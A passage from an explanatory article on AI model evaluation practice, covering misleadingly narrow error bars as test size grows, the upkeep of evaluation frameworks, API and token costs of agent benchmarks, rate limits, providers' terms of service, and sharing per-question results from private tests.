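More questions make this worse. Suppose the models are equally good and a short output limit on B's host causes the whole gap. With 1,000 questions, the tester would rightly hesitate to call A better, but with 10,000 and the same pattern of answers, the error would fall to 0.35 points and A's lead would look almost certain.

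Messing showed the same effect for judges and prompts. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed while the error from the choice of judge stayed the same. In two of his applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

A tester can measure some of this variation by repeating part of the test with a second host, prompt or setup. If B's score moves by three points between two hosts, the report should give that figure beside the 1.1. Combining the two figures into a single error bar would be hard to justify, since two hosts are too few to estimate how much scores vary across hosts in general.

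### The cost of upkeep and testing

Adapters need constant maintenance. HELM lost its regular support even though a well-known university was behind it. Its maintainers have stopped adding features and invite volunteers to repair adapters, but volunteers have little reason to test interfaces they don't use. Inspect has a better chance of keeping its adapters working because it has government backing.

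API bills are a larger obstacle for agent tests. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that repeating everything eight times would cost $320,000. A single run of one model on GAIA, a test for general assistants, could cost up to $2,829.

Testers can often shorten a question-and-answer test. One method estimates a model's MMLU score from 100 questions instead of 14,000, with an error of about 2%. That is accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to confirm the two-point gap in the example. Agent tests are harder to shorten, and the best methods reduce their cost to between a third and a half of the original.

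Token limits affect the fairness of a comparison as well as its cost. At the prices Ghosh and colleagues quote for two older models, a dollar buys about 13,000 output tokens from Claude Opus 4.1 and 2.5 million from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Giving both models the same budget in dollars would heavily favour Gemini, but an equal token budget would hide the difference in price from customers. Publishing scores at several budgets, with the cost of each, avoids this choice. Spending more also doesn't reliably improve the score. On a test of web browsing, one agent with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another with GPT-5 cost $171 and scored 42%.

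UK AISI runs its own layer between researchers and providers to record calls and control spending. If such a layer stops a test when the money runs out, a framework that gives two models each question before moving to the next will still have complete pairs of answers to compare.

Rate limits can make an affordable test slow. OpenCompass' examples use a rate of one request per second. At that rate, asking 1,000 questions five times takes under an hour and a half, but an agent test with 1,000 tasks, 50 requests per task and five repetitions takes almost three days. A provider could update the model in that time, so the log should include the date and time of every answer.

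Providers' terms of service often forbid customers to bypass safety measures or to use a model's output to develop a competing one. The first rule could affect teams that test for dangerous abilities, and the second could affect teams that want to train their own judge on a closed model's verdicts. Both should ask for written permission before they start. Even testers with special access can be short of time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers reported that they were getting far less time with new models before release.

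The owners of a private test have another reason to withhold data, because publishing the questions would let developers train on them. They could still make paired comparisons possible by releasing each model's mark on each question, with the questions identified only by codes. They would probably have to publish this list separately, because Every Eval Ever's file for individual answers requires a field for the question's content.
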